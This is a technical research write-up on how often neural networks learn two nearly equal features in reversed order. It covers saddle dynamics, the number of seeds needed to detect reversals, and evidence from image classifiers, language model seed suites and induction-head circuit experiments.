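The stronger mode takes over at the rate (s₁ − s₂)/τ, compared with its initial growth rate of s₁/τ. For strengths of 1.05 and 1, the takeover rate is 0.05/τ, about one-twentieth of the initial rate. We derived the takeover rate from the equations, and it is not a published result.

After the brief early phase that makes incoming and outgoing weights equal, the ratio p₁/p₂ grows at this same slow rate throughout training. If the weaker mode starts ahead, the stronger one therefore draws level at time

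T = τ ln(p₂(0)/p₁(0)) / (s₁ − s₂).

With Gaussian initial weights, τ = 1 and typical overlaps of one millionth, the neuron first learns something at about time 7, usually a mixture of the two modes. The table shows how often the weaker mode has the larger share.

| Training time | Runs in which the weaker mode leads |
|---|---|
| 7 | 39% |
| 20 | 22% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.4% |

Half of the runs that are reversed at time 7 stay reversed until after time 23, more than three times as long as the original learning took. Switching completely from the weaker mode to the stronger one lowers the remaining error by only 9%, so someone who stops training when the error levels off could easily stop before the switch happens.

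The same calculation applies to networks with more hidden neurons. If every hidden direction is already in use, a missing stronger mode grows at a rate proportional to the difference between its strength and that of the weakest learned mode, which it gradually replaces. This correction is slow when the two strengths are nearly equal. If a spare neuron leaves even one hidden direction free, the missing mode can grow there at a rate proportional to its full strength, as in ordinary learning.

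Saddles can cause much longer delays in other problems. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) proved in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* that plain gradient descent can take exponentially long to escape saddles, even with fairly natural random starts. Adding random perturbations reduces the escape time to polynomial. The one-neuron delay is mild by comparison, since it is inversely proportional to the gap and depends only logarithmically on the head start.

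### When the choice is permanent

Unlike a linear network, a single neuron with a fourth-degree link can stay aligned with the weaker of two hidden directions. Suppose it has aligned with the weaker direction and has a small overlap c with the stronger one. The pull towards the stronger direction is proportional to c³, but the pull back towards the weaker one is proportional to c. However strong the other signal is, the pull back is larger when c is small enough. In the linear network, both effects are proportional to the small component, so the network moves towards the stronger signal.

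To make this neuron switch, a disturbance would have to rotate it past the boundary between the two directions. Under the growth equations given earlier, the required rotation is about 44 degrees at a strength ratio of 1.05, 35 degrees at a ratio of 2, and 6 degrees at a ratio of 100. Small random steps are therefore unlikely to correct the choice unless the strengths are very different. A second free neuron avoids the problem by learning the stronger direction.

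In the spiked tensor problem, Ben Arous and colleagues proved that for p ≥ 3, once a guess has recovered a spike, it stays close to that spike up to any later time fixed in advance, with probability tending to one as the dimension grows. If all the overlaps start positive, the guesses recover every spike even if their order is reversed, so a reversal can permanently change only which guess recovers which spike.

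That pairing affects the objective because each pair contributes the guess's fixed weight times the spike's strength. In the earlier example with strengths 3, 2 and 1, the best pairing would score 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, while the pairing that greedy maximum selection produced scores 6 + 3 + 2 = 11. Small movements of the guesses can't raise the score above 11, so gradient flow never reaches 14.

When p is odd, a spike whose overlaps all start negative is never found, because negative overlaps stay near zero. With two guesses, this happens to a given spike in a quarter of runs, regardless of its strength. A spike can also be missed when the only guess that had a positive overlap with it finds the other spike instead. If the initial overlaps are independent and Gaussian, the selection rule implies that, for two spikes of nearly equal strength, the guesses find both in about 35% of runs and neither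 in about 6%. These percentages are calculated from the rule and are not published results.

A spike can also be missed because it is weak. In a simulation by Ben Arous and colleagues with spike strengths of 2, 1 and 0.1, the guesses recovered the first two spikes but not the third, which was lost in the noise.

### Does one random choice affect the next?

If training passes several saddles, the direction it takes from each one could be independently random, or the direction it takes from the first could determine the later ones. A theory of noisy heteroclinic networks describes both possibilities. A heteroclinic network is a set of saddles joined by heteroclinic orbits, which are paths that lead from one saddle to another. The theory concerns general dynamical systems, and "network" here does not mean a neural network.

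Almada Monter (2018), in *Scaling Limit for the Diffusion Exit Problem*, works through the simplest case, a single saddle in a plane. One coordinate, x, expands at rate λ, and the other, y, contracts at rate μ. Small random noise of size ε acts on both. The system starts at x = 0 and y = 1, so the noise decides whether it leaves to the left or to the right. Leaving takes a time of about (1/λ) ln(1/ε), during which the starting value of y shrinks to about

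ε^(μ/λ).

The noise in y is of order ε, say 0.001. If contraction is twice as fast as expansion, the remaining trace of y's starting value is about one millionth, which is much smaller than the noise. If contraction is half as fast as expansion, the trace is about 0.03, which is much larger than the noise, so y keeps its original sign. When y becomes the expanding coordinate at the next saddle, its sign determines which way the system leaves.

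Bakhtin (2007), in *Noisy Heteroclinic Networks*, followed this effect along whole sequences of saddles. In one example, the system meets up to three saddles and can leave the region at four points. In the limit of small noise, the probabilities are:

| | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction faster | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Expansion faster | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

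In the first row, the choice of direction at each saddle is random and unaffected by the earlier path. In the second, only the first choice is random, and it determines all the later ones. When the two rates are equal, the later choices are still random but the earlier path biases them. Bakhtin also found that a saddle can remove all influence of the earlier path only if it has a single expanding direction. With more than one, an existing bias can carry over to the next saddle even if contraction is fast.

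These zero probabilities hold only for a limited time. Bakhtin, Chen and Pajor-Gyulai (2022), in *Rare Transitions in Noisy Heteroclinic Networks*, showed for systems in a plane that many of the apparently forbidden exits do occur, with a probability that falls as a power of ε. To take such an exit, the system usually has to stay near certain earlier saddles for longer than normal, which gives contraction more time to erase the memory. An early choice can therefore look final and still change if the system runs for long enough.

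### How far this theory applies to training

Hu and Li (2017), in *On the fast convergence of random perturbations of the gradient flow*, adapted some of Bakhtin's earlier arguments to a continuous-time model of stochastic gradient descent. They bounded the average time needed to pass k saddles. For a small learning rate η, the bound is about

(k/2γ)(1/η) ln(1/η)

training steps, where γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves downwards at each saddle. With three saddles, γ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, this is about 690 steps. Hu and Li didn't study whether the choice at one saddle influences the choice at the next.

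Their result and Bakhtin's both assume isolated saddles with no flat directions, and noise that acts in every direction. Linear networks violate these assumptions. Rotating the hidden layer turns one saddle into a continuous family of saddles, and with three or more weight matrices the loss has no curvature at the origin. Batch noise also can't start a mode whose weights are all zero. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* cites a related result by Wang and Jacot, that this kind of noise can't make a deep linear network jump from a lower-rank solution to a higher-rank one. More generally, proving that training moves from saddle to saddle throughout is an open problem, especially for deeper networks, according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025).

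According to the growth equations for a linear network with one hidden layer and spare neurons, while the network is learning one mode, the others continue to grow in the free hidden directions. They keep their initial head starts, so without batch noise the initial weights determine the later choices as well as the first. Choices between separate pairs of modes are nearly independent in a wide network, because different modes have independent initial overlaps.

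The orders in which two pairs of modes are learned are correlated if the pairs share a mode. Suppose modes A, B and C have equal strength and were chosen in advance. C comes before B in half of all runs, but in only a third of the runs where B comes before A, because B probably started with a large overlap in those runs.

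## Do order reversals appear in practical networks, and how many seeds does it take to see them?

Order reversals appear in small trained networks. In the group tasks that Chughtai, Chan and Nanda studied, for example, two networks could learn the same representations in different orders. Image classifiers and language models seem to follow a broadly stable order, but hardly any of that evidence concerns two features of nearly equal strength. Many studies train ten networks or fewer per setting, and several measure final performance instead of order, so they would often miss a reversal that occurs in one run out of twenty.

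### How many agreeing runs are enough?

Suppose a network learns the weaker of two features first in a fraction q of all runs. Then n runs all show the same order with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ + qⁿ.

The second term, the probability that every run is reversed, is usually tiny. When q is 20%, five runs all show the same order about a third of the time, so five matching runs are weak evidence that the order is fixed.

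| Reversal rate | Five runs all agree | Ten runs all agree | Agreeing runs needed to exclude this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

The last column uses the usual 95% standard: an experiment with no reversals excludes a given reversal rate if the chance of seeing none at that rate is below 5%. At a 5% reversal rate, the chance of seeing none is 5.1% in 58 runs and 4.8% in 59, so excluding that rate takes 59 runs. Excluding a rate q takes about 3/q runs, which is also how many give a 95% chance of seeing at least one reversal if the rate is q.

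Three seeds that all give the same order don't rule out even an exact tie, because three fair coin tosses all match a quarter of the time. In theory, a linear network with 100 hidden neurons and a 5% gap reverses the order in only 0.09% of runs. At that rate, it would take about 1,100 runs on average to see the first reversal, and about 3,300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Measuring the reversal rate takes more runs than detecting a single reversal. If 17 out of 100 runs are reversed, the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 26%.

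The order of a long list is less repeatable than the order of any one pair. With ten features and a 5% reversal rate for each of the nine neighbouring pairs, about 37% of runs contain at least one reversal if the pairs are independent. A researcher who checks every pair after training will therefore often find a reversal, so it is better to choose the pair of interest beforehand.

### Finding the cause of a reversal

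When one seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, comparing two seeds can't show whether the weights or the data order caused a reversal. Using separate seeds partly solves this problem. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* varies its model seed and data seed independently to estimate how much each contributes to the differences between runs.

Fixing one seed and varying the other can still mislead if the two interact. In *The FID Lottery*, the initialization with the best average score came first in only 5 of 15 combinations of data order and training noise. Most initializations ranked in the top three for some combinations and the bottom three for others. Testing all the initializations with a single data order would have led to the wrong conclusion about many of them.

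A crossed design avoids this. Ten sets of initial weights, each trained with the same ten data orders, give 100 runs. Runs that share initial weights will agree on which feature comes first if the initial weights decide it, and runs that share a data order will agree if the data order does. In a linear network both add to the same log-lead, so some initial weights would give the same result with every data order, while those near the borderline could go either way. Repeating a few runs with identical seeds shows how much variation comes from rounding differences between processors.

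Varying the gap between two strengths tests the theory more directly, because the measured reversal rates can be compared with the predicted ones, such as 42%, 17% and 3% for ten neurons at gaps of 1%, 5% and 10%. Two hundred runs per gap would measure each rate with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points or less. Changing the network's width is another check, and it takes fewer runs. At a 5% gap, 50 runs should contain eight or nine reversals with ten neurons and almost certainly none with 100 neurons. There is no reason to expect reversals caused by unstable training to follow this pattern.

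An experimenter can also swap the two modes' initial overlaps. In a linear network, this means exchanging the modes' input directions in the first layer's weights and their output directions in the last layer's. Each mode then has the other's head start, and nothing else changes. With Gaussian weights, the swapped start is as likely as the original.

The swap changes the weaker mode's log-lead from L to −L. With full batches, the weaker mode can come first only if its log-lead is positive, so at most one run in each pair can be reversed. For ten neurons and a 5% gap, one run should be reversed in about 34% of pairs. If both runs in a pair were reversed, something other than the initial overlaps must have influenced the order.

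### Deciding when a feature counts as learned

The definition of "learned" can create a reversal or hide one. Suppose a network's accuracy on skill A rises early but levels off at 60%, while its accuracy on skill B rises later and reaches 95%. The network learns A first if the threshold for "learned" is 50% accuracy, but learns only B if the threshold is 80%.

When two features' learning curves are close, the choice of threshold can change which feature counts as learned first, even if both reach full strength. In the earlier example with ten neurons and a 5% gap, the share of reversed runs fell from 21% to 13% as the threshold rose from 10% to 90% of final strength.

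Infrequent checkpoints can hide reversals. With strengths of 1.05 and 1 and equal overlaps, the modes reach half strength 0.31 time units apart. If the experimenter saves the network once per time unit, a checkpoint falls between these two moments in only 31% of runs, and in the rest both modes first count as learned at the same checkpoint.

Test noise can create apparent order reversals. An accuracy near 50%, measured on 100 questions, has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of 7 points. Two skills whose true accuracies differ by 5 points can therefore swap places in the measurements without any change in the network. It helps to use larger tests, to report the order at several thresholds, and to count a skill as learned only once its accuracy stays above the threshold.

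### Image classifiers largely agree on which images are easy

Some of the strongest evidence for a shared order concerns individual examples, not features. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, in *Let’s Agree to Agree* (2020), trained 27 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photo collection, with different initial weights and batches. After each epoch, they calculated the share of networks that classified each image correctly. Most shares were near 0 or 1, whereas if the networks had learned independently, most would have been close to the average accuracy. The networks had therefore mostly learned the same images by the same time.

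They then averaged each image's share over all epochs, so images that networks learn early get high scores. The scores from two separate groups of 13 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet.

Averaging over 13 networks removes most of the variation between seeds, however, so 0.99 overstates how well two individual runs agree. The Spearman–Brown formula relates the reliability of an average to that of its parts. It implies that two individual networks need a correlation of only about 0.88 to produce the published figure. (This is a calculation from the published correlation, and it assumes that each network's deviations are independent.)

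The shared order disappeared on some artificial tasks. Hacohen and colleagues trained 100 networks on striped patches from 12 overlapping classes that differed in orientation and colour, and the networks seemed to learn the patches in different orders. Another 100 networks learned to separate two largely overlapping clouds of random points, and their results resembled what independent learning would produce.

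They also shuffled the labels on photos of small mammals. To measure agreement, they used a score that is 0 if a quantity takes only two values and 2 if it follows a bell curve. With the true labels, the score for the shares stayed at or below 0.22 throughout training. With shuffled labels, it never fell below 1.07, although the networks still learned the training images perfectly.

These results are consistent with the order becoming random when no example is much easier than another. But Hacohen and colleagues did not measure signal strengths, and the result with shuffled labels has another possible explanation. A network that has to memorize each image separately may have few common features to learn in any order.

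The data alone don't determine the order either. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned the images in another collection, CIFAR-10, in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with neural networks' order.

### Equally predictive features need not be tied

Two features can predict a label equally well and still differ greatly in how easily a network learns them. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on artificial images in which two features each determined the label. For example, every triangle might be red, so the network could use either shape or colour. After training, they tested how accurately a linear classifier could predict each feature from the network's internal activity.

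When colour and shape both predicted the label, colour was easier to read from the trained networks. Shape was easier to read than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks. In some cases, training made the less readable feature harder to read than it had been at the start, although that feature still predicted the label perfectly.

Hermann and Lampinen's experiment could not have detected reversals caused by the initial weights. They repeated each experiment on five different splits of the images but used the same initial weights throughout, so any advantage those weights gave one feature was present every time. They also examined trained networks and did not record which feature the networks learned first. Both architectures gave the same ranking, however, so unequal difficulty is a better explanation than a chance advantage in the initial weights.

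Making two features equally predictive isn't enough to create a tie, because a nonlinear network may start with a much larger response to one of them.

### Language models trained with several seeds

The fifty language models of van der Wal and colleagues come in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. To compare how the models developed, the researchers fitted a statistical model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states, based on measurements such as the average size of the weights. In 48 of the 50 runs, the states followed one another in a simple sequence, and runs of the same size usually changed state at similar steps.

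The two exceptions were the 410-million-parameter runs that had error spikes. Both entered one of the states too early, never made the usual transition to the next, and later returned to an earlier state. These irregularities began long before performance fell. Unstable optimization of this kind could change the order in which a model learns two skills even if their signal strengths differ widely. A study of reversals should therefore report runs with error spikes separately.

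The states describe the weights, not particular skills, so this analysis doesn't show whether skills appeared in the same order. If all ten seeds of one size had agreed about a pair of skills, that would rule out only reversal rates above 26%. If all fifty runs had agreed and shared a single reversal rate, the limit would be about 6%. The seed in these models also changes both the initial weights and the contents of the batches, so comparing runs can't separate their effects.

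Other suites also have several seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues list 25 versions of the language model BERT, only five of which have intermediate checkpoints, and ten training runs of GPT-2 with 600 checkpoints each. Another group trained ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters and analysed 21 checkpoints of each, but did not release them. With public checkpoints, researchers can test the order in which skills appear for each seed without training new models.

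Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four seeds of a model with 3 million parameters. They mapped how its attention heads, the parts that gather information from earlier tokens, were involved in predicting different kinds of text. The maps developed very similarly for all four seeds, with some differences in detail. However, they compared overall structure, and even with a reversal rate of 20%, all four runs would learn a particular pair in the same order 41% of the time.

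Larger models are usually trained with fewer seeds because each run costs so much. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a short initial phase of training on artificial sequences helps language models with 3 billion parameters. Its main experiments used one run per setting, and a follow-up used three seeds. The average benchmark gain was stable across seeds, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. The grammar result concerns performance, not the order of learning, but it shows that a single seed can give the wrong sign for a small effect.

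### The order of skills across different language models

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, measured the order in which models learn skills, but they compared different models instead of repeated runs of one model. They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 small tasks. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as copying a word or changing its form, and 38 combined several steps. They counted a task as learned once a model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

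With a threshold of 80%, the rank correlation between two models' learning orders averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early in every model, followed by tasks such as changing letters to upper case, then changes of word form, then translation. The models differed in seed, size and often training data, so this broad order is unlikely to depend on the seed.

We can learn little about close pairs from these correlations. If the first task in a list of 91 swapped places with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, the rank correlation between the old and new lists would still be above 0.999. The researchers also used only about 20 checkpoints per model, so several of the 91 tasks must often have passed the threshold at the same checkpoint.

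The agreement also depended on the definition of "learned". When Liu and colleagues set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best accuracy, the correlations fell substantially. They suggest that a weak model can reach this threshold without having acquired a useful skill, because its best accuracy is low. A linear network with enough hidden neurons doesn't have this problem, because every mode reaches its full strength.

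Some apparent reversals may come from the tests themselves. In 22 of 76 comparisons, a model passed the accuracy threshold on a combined task before it did on at least one of the task's simpler parts. In three of these, all of which involved naming a word's first letter, the model passed both parts later. A combined task should be no easier than its parts, so whether a model passes may depend partly on how the question is asked and scored.

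### When final results split into two groups

Large numbers of seeds can reveal differences that three or four would miss. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers. They trained on examples of length up to 35 and tested at length 40. At many network sizes, the results formed two groups, one that mostly succeeded on the longer sums and one that mostly failed.

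A pass mark can make results appear to form two groups, because it turns small differences in error into success or failure. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by replacing the share of correct answers with a continuous measure, the largest error on any single token of the answer, and still found two groups.

Training large language models hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the researchers imitated new seeds. They took Qwen2.5, a trained language model, randomized its last attention layer and its output layer, and continued training on a mixture of news articles and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. The results for the version with 0.5 billion parameters depended on the share of questions:

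| Share of multiple-choice questions | Results across 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0%, because the model didn't answer in the required format |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at or above the 25% expected from guessing |
| Above 20% | All around or above 25% |

The 80 successes out of 80 in the last row rule out failure rates above about 4%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters already succeeded consistently when questions made up 10% of the data.

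Zhao and colleagues suggest that skills compete for capacity in a small model, and that the initial weights and data order influence which ones it learns. If so, learning one skill first could prevent a network from learning another, much as a linear network with one hidden neuron can hold only one mode. But the experiments compare models at the end of training and don't record the order of learning. A model that failed may have used its capacity for a competing skill, or it may have been learning the right skill too slowly to finish in time. Measuring both skills throughout training would distinguish these explanations.

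### Thousands of seeds and three competing circuits

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) directly varied the initial strengths in a study of induction heads, which are pairs of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. A transformer with three layers and one head per layer can build this circuit from any two of its layers.

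The researchers trained several thousand networks. In each, they gave random initial strengths between 0 and 0.6 to one component of the 1–2 circuit and one component of the 2–3 circuit, and set all other relevant components to zero. After training, they measured the error with only one circuit's components kept at a time, and counted the circuit with the lowest error as the winner.

A map of the winners had sharp boundaries between the 2–3 circuit and the other two. Near such a boundary, a small change in an initial strength changes which circuit wins, while elsewhere the winner is predictable. The linear theory predicts the same pattern for two modes when batch noise is low.

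However, a circuit's own initial strength did not always predict whether it won. The 2–3 circuit tended to win when its component started strong, but the 1–3 circuit benefited when the 1–2 circuit's component started strong, perhaps because those two circuits share a component in the first layer. The 1–2 circuit seemed to need both its own component and the 2–3 circuit's component to start strong. Musat and colleagues suggest that the 2–3 circuit then suppresses the 1–3 circuit, allowing the 1–2 circuit to win. Greedy maximum selection scores each candidate separately, so it can't capture these indirect effects.

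All three circuits do the same job, so the experiment shows which parts of the network take on a function, but not which function the network learns first. The researchers also restricted the weights to seven chosen directions after every training step, which made the competition easier to follow but isn't done in ordinary training.

### An optimizer that can favour weak features

Moon, Si and Yun (2026) found in *Minor First, Major Last* that the order in which features became prominent differed between two seeds. They studied sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer that moves a short distance ρ to a nearby point where the error is higher, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Their model is a two-layer linear network in which each feature has one weight per layer.

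If those two weights are equal, a feature of strength μ grows at the percentage rate

2μ(1 − ρμ/n),

after a change of time units. Here n² is the sum, over all features, of μ² times the squares of the feature's two weights. The rate is highest for a strength of n/(2ρ), so small weights favour weak features. If ρ is 1 and n is 4, a feature of strength 2 grows fastest, at a rate of 2, while one of strength 6 shrinks at a rate of 6. By the time n reaches 12, the feature of strength 6 grows fastest. Within a certain range of initial scales, the optimizer therefore amplifies weak features before strong ones whatever the seed. Gradient descent from the same equal starting weights favoured the strongest feature throughout.

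The next experiment used random Gaussian weights and six features of strengths 1 to 6. With one seed, the second through sixth features became prominent roughly in order, except for the fourth, which never did. With another, the sequence ran from the third to the sixth. The strengths are far apart, so these are not near ties. The starting values varied widely because each feature had only one weight per layer.

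The optimizer may not have caused this sequence. Moon and colleagues report a ρ of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.65 for the initial weights. With these values, n starts at about 9, so the formula gives the strongest feature the highest growth rate from the beginning. Weaker features could still dominate early because they started larger, and ordinary gradient descent would then produce a similar sequence. Running gradient descent from the same two random starts would show whether the optimizer made a difference.

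### Has anyone varied the gap and counted reversals?

None of these studies varied a measured gap between two signal strengths and counted how often the order reversed. Huang and colleagues came closest with their spiked-tensor experiment, but they tested a single strength ratio, and their method finds only one spike per run.

The missing experiment would be easiest to run in a linear network, because the experimenter can set the singular values exactly and networks with 10 or 100 hidden neurons are small enough to train thousands of times. It would test the predicted reversal rates, but not whether they carry over to transformers.

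For transformers, a simpler network that Musat and colleagues also studied offers a starting point. It has two layers and can predict the next token in two ways, by recalling a memorized pair of tokens or by copying from earlier in the text with an induction head. Memorization came first in their experiments. Once memorization is complete, their theory predicts that the gradient for the induction head falls to a fraction

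r + (1 − r)v

of its usual size. Here r is the share of questions about rare tokens, which the network can't memorize, and v is the share of the remaining questions for which the memorized answer is wrong. If both are 10%, the gradient falls to 19%. Repeating the relevant pair b times in a long text has the opposite effect and multiplies the gradient by about b.

An experimenter could adjust these quantities in small steps and train several hundred seeds at each setting. Equal gradients wouldn't guarantee a tie, because the induction head needs three components to grow together and memorization needs only one. The experimenter would have to find the tie from the results, as the setting where each skill is learned first in half the runs, and then measure how quickly the order becomes reliable on either side.
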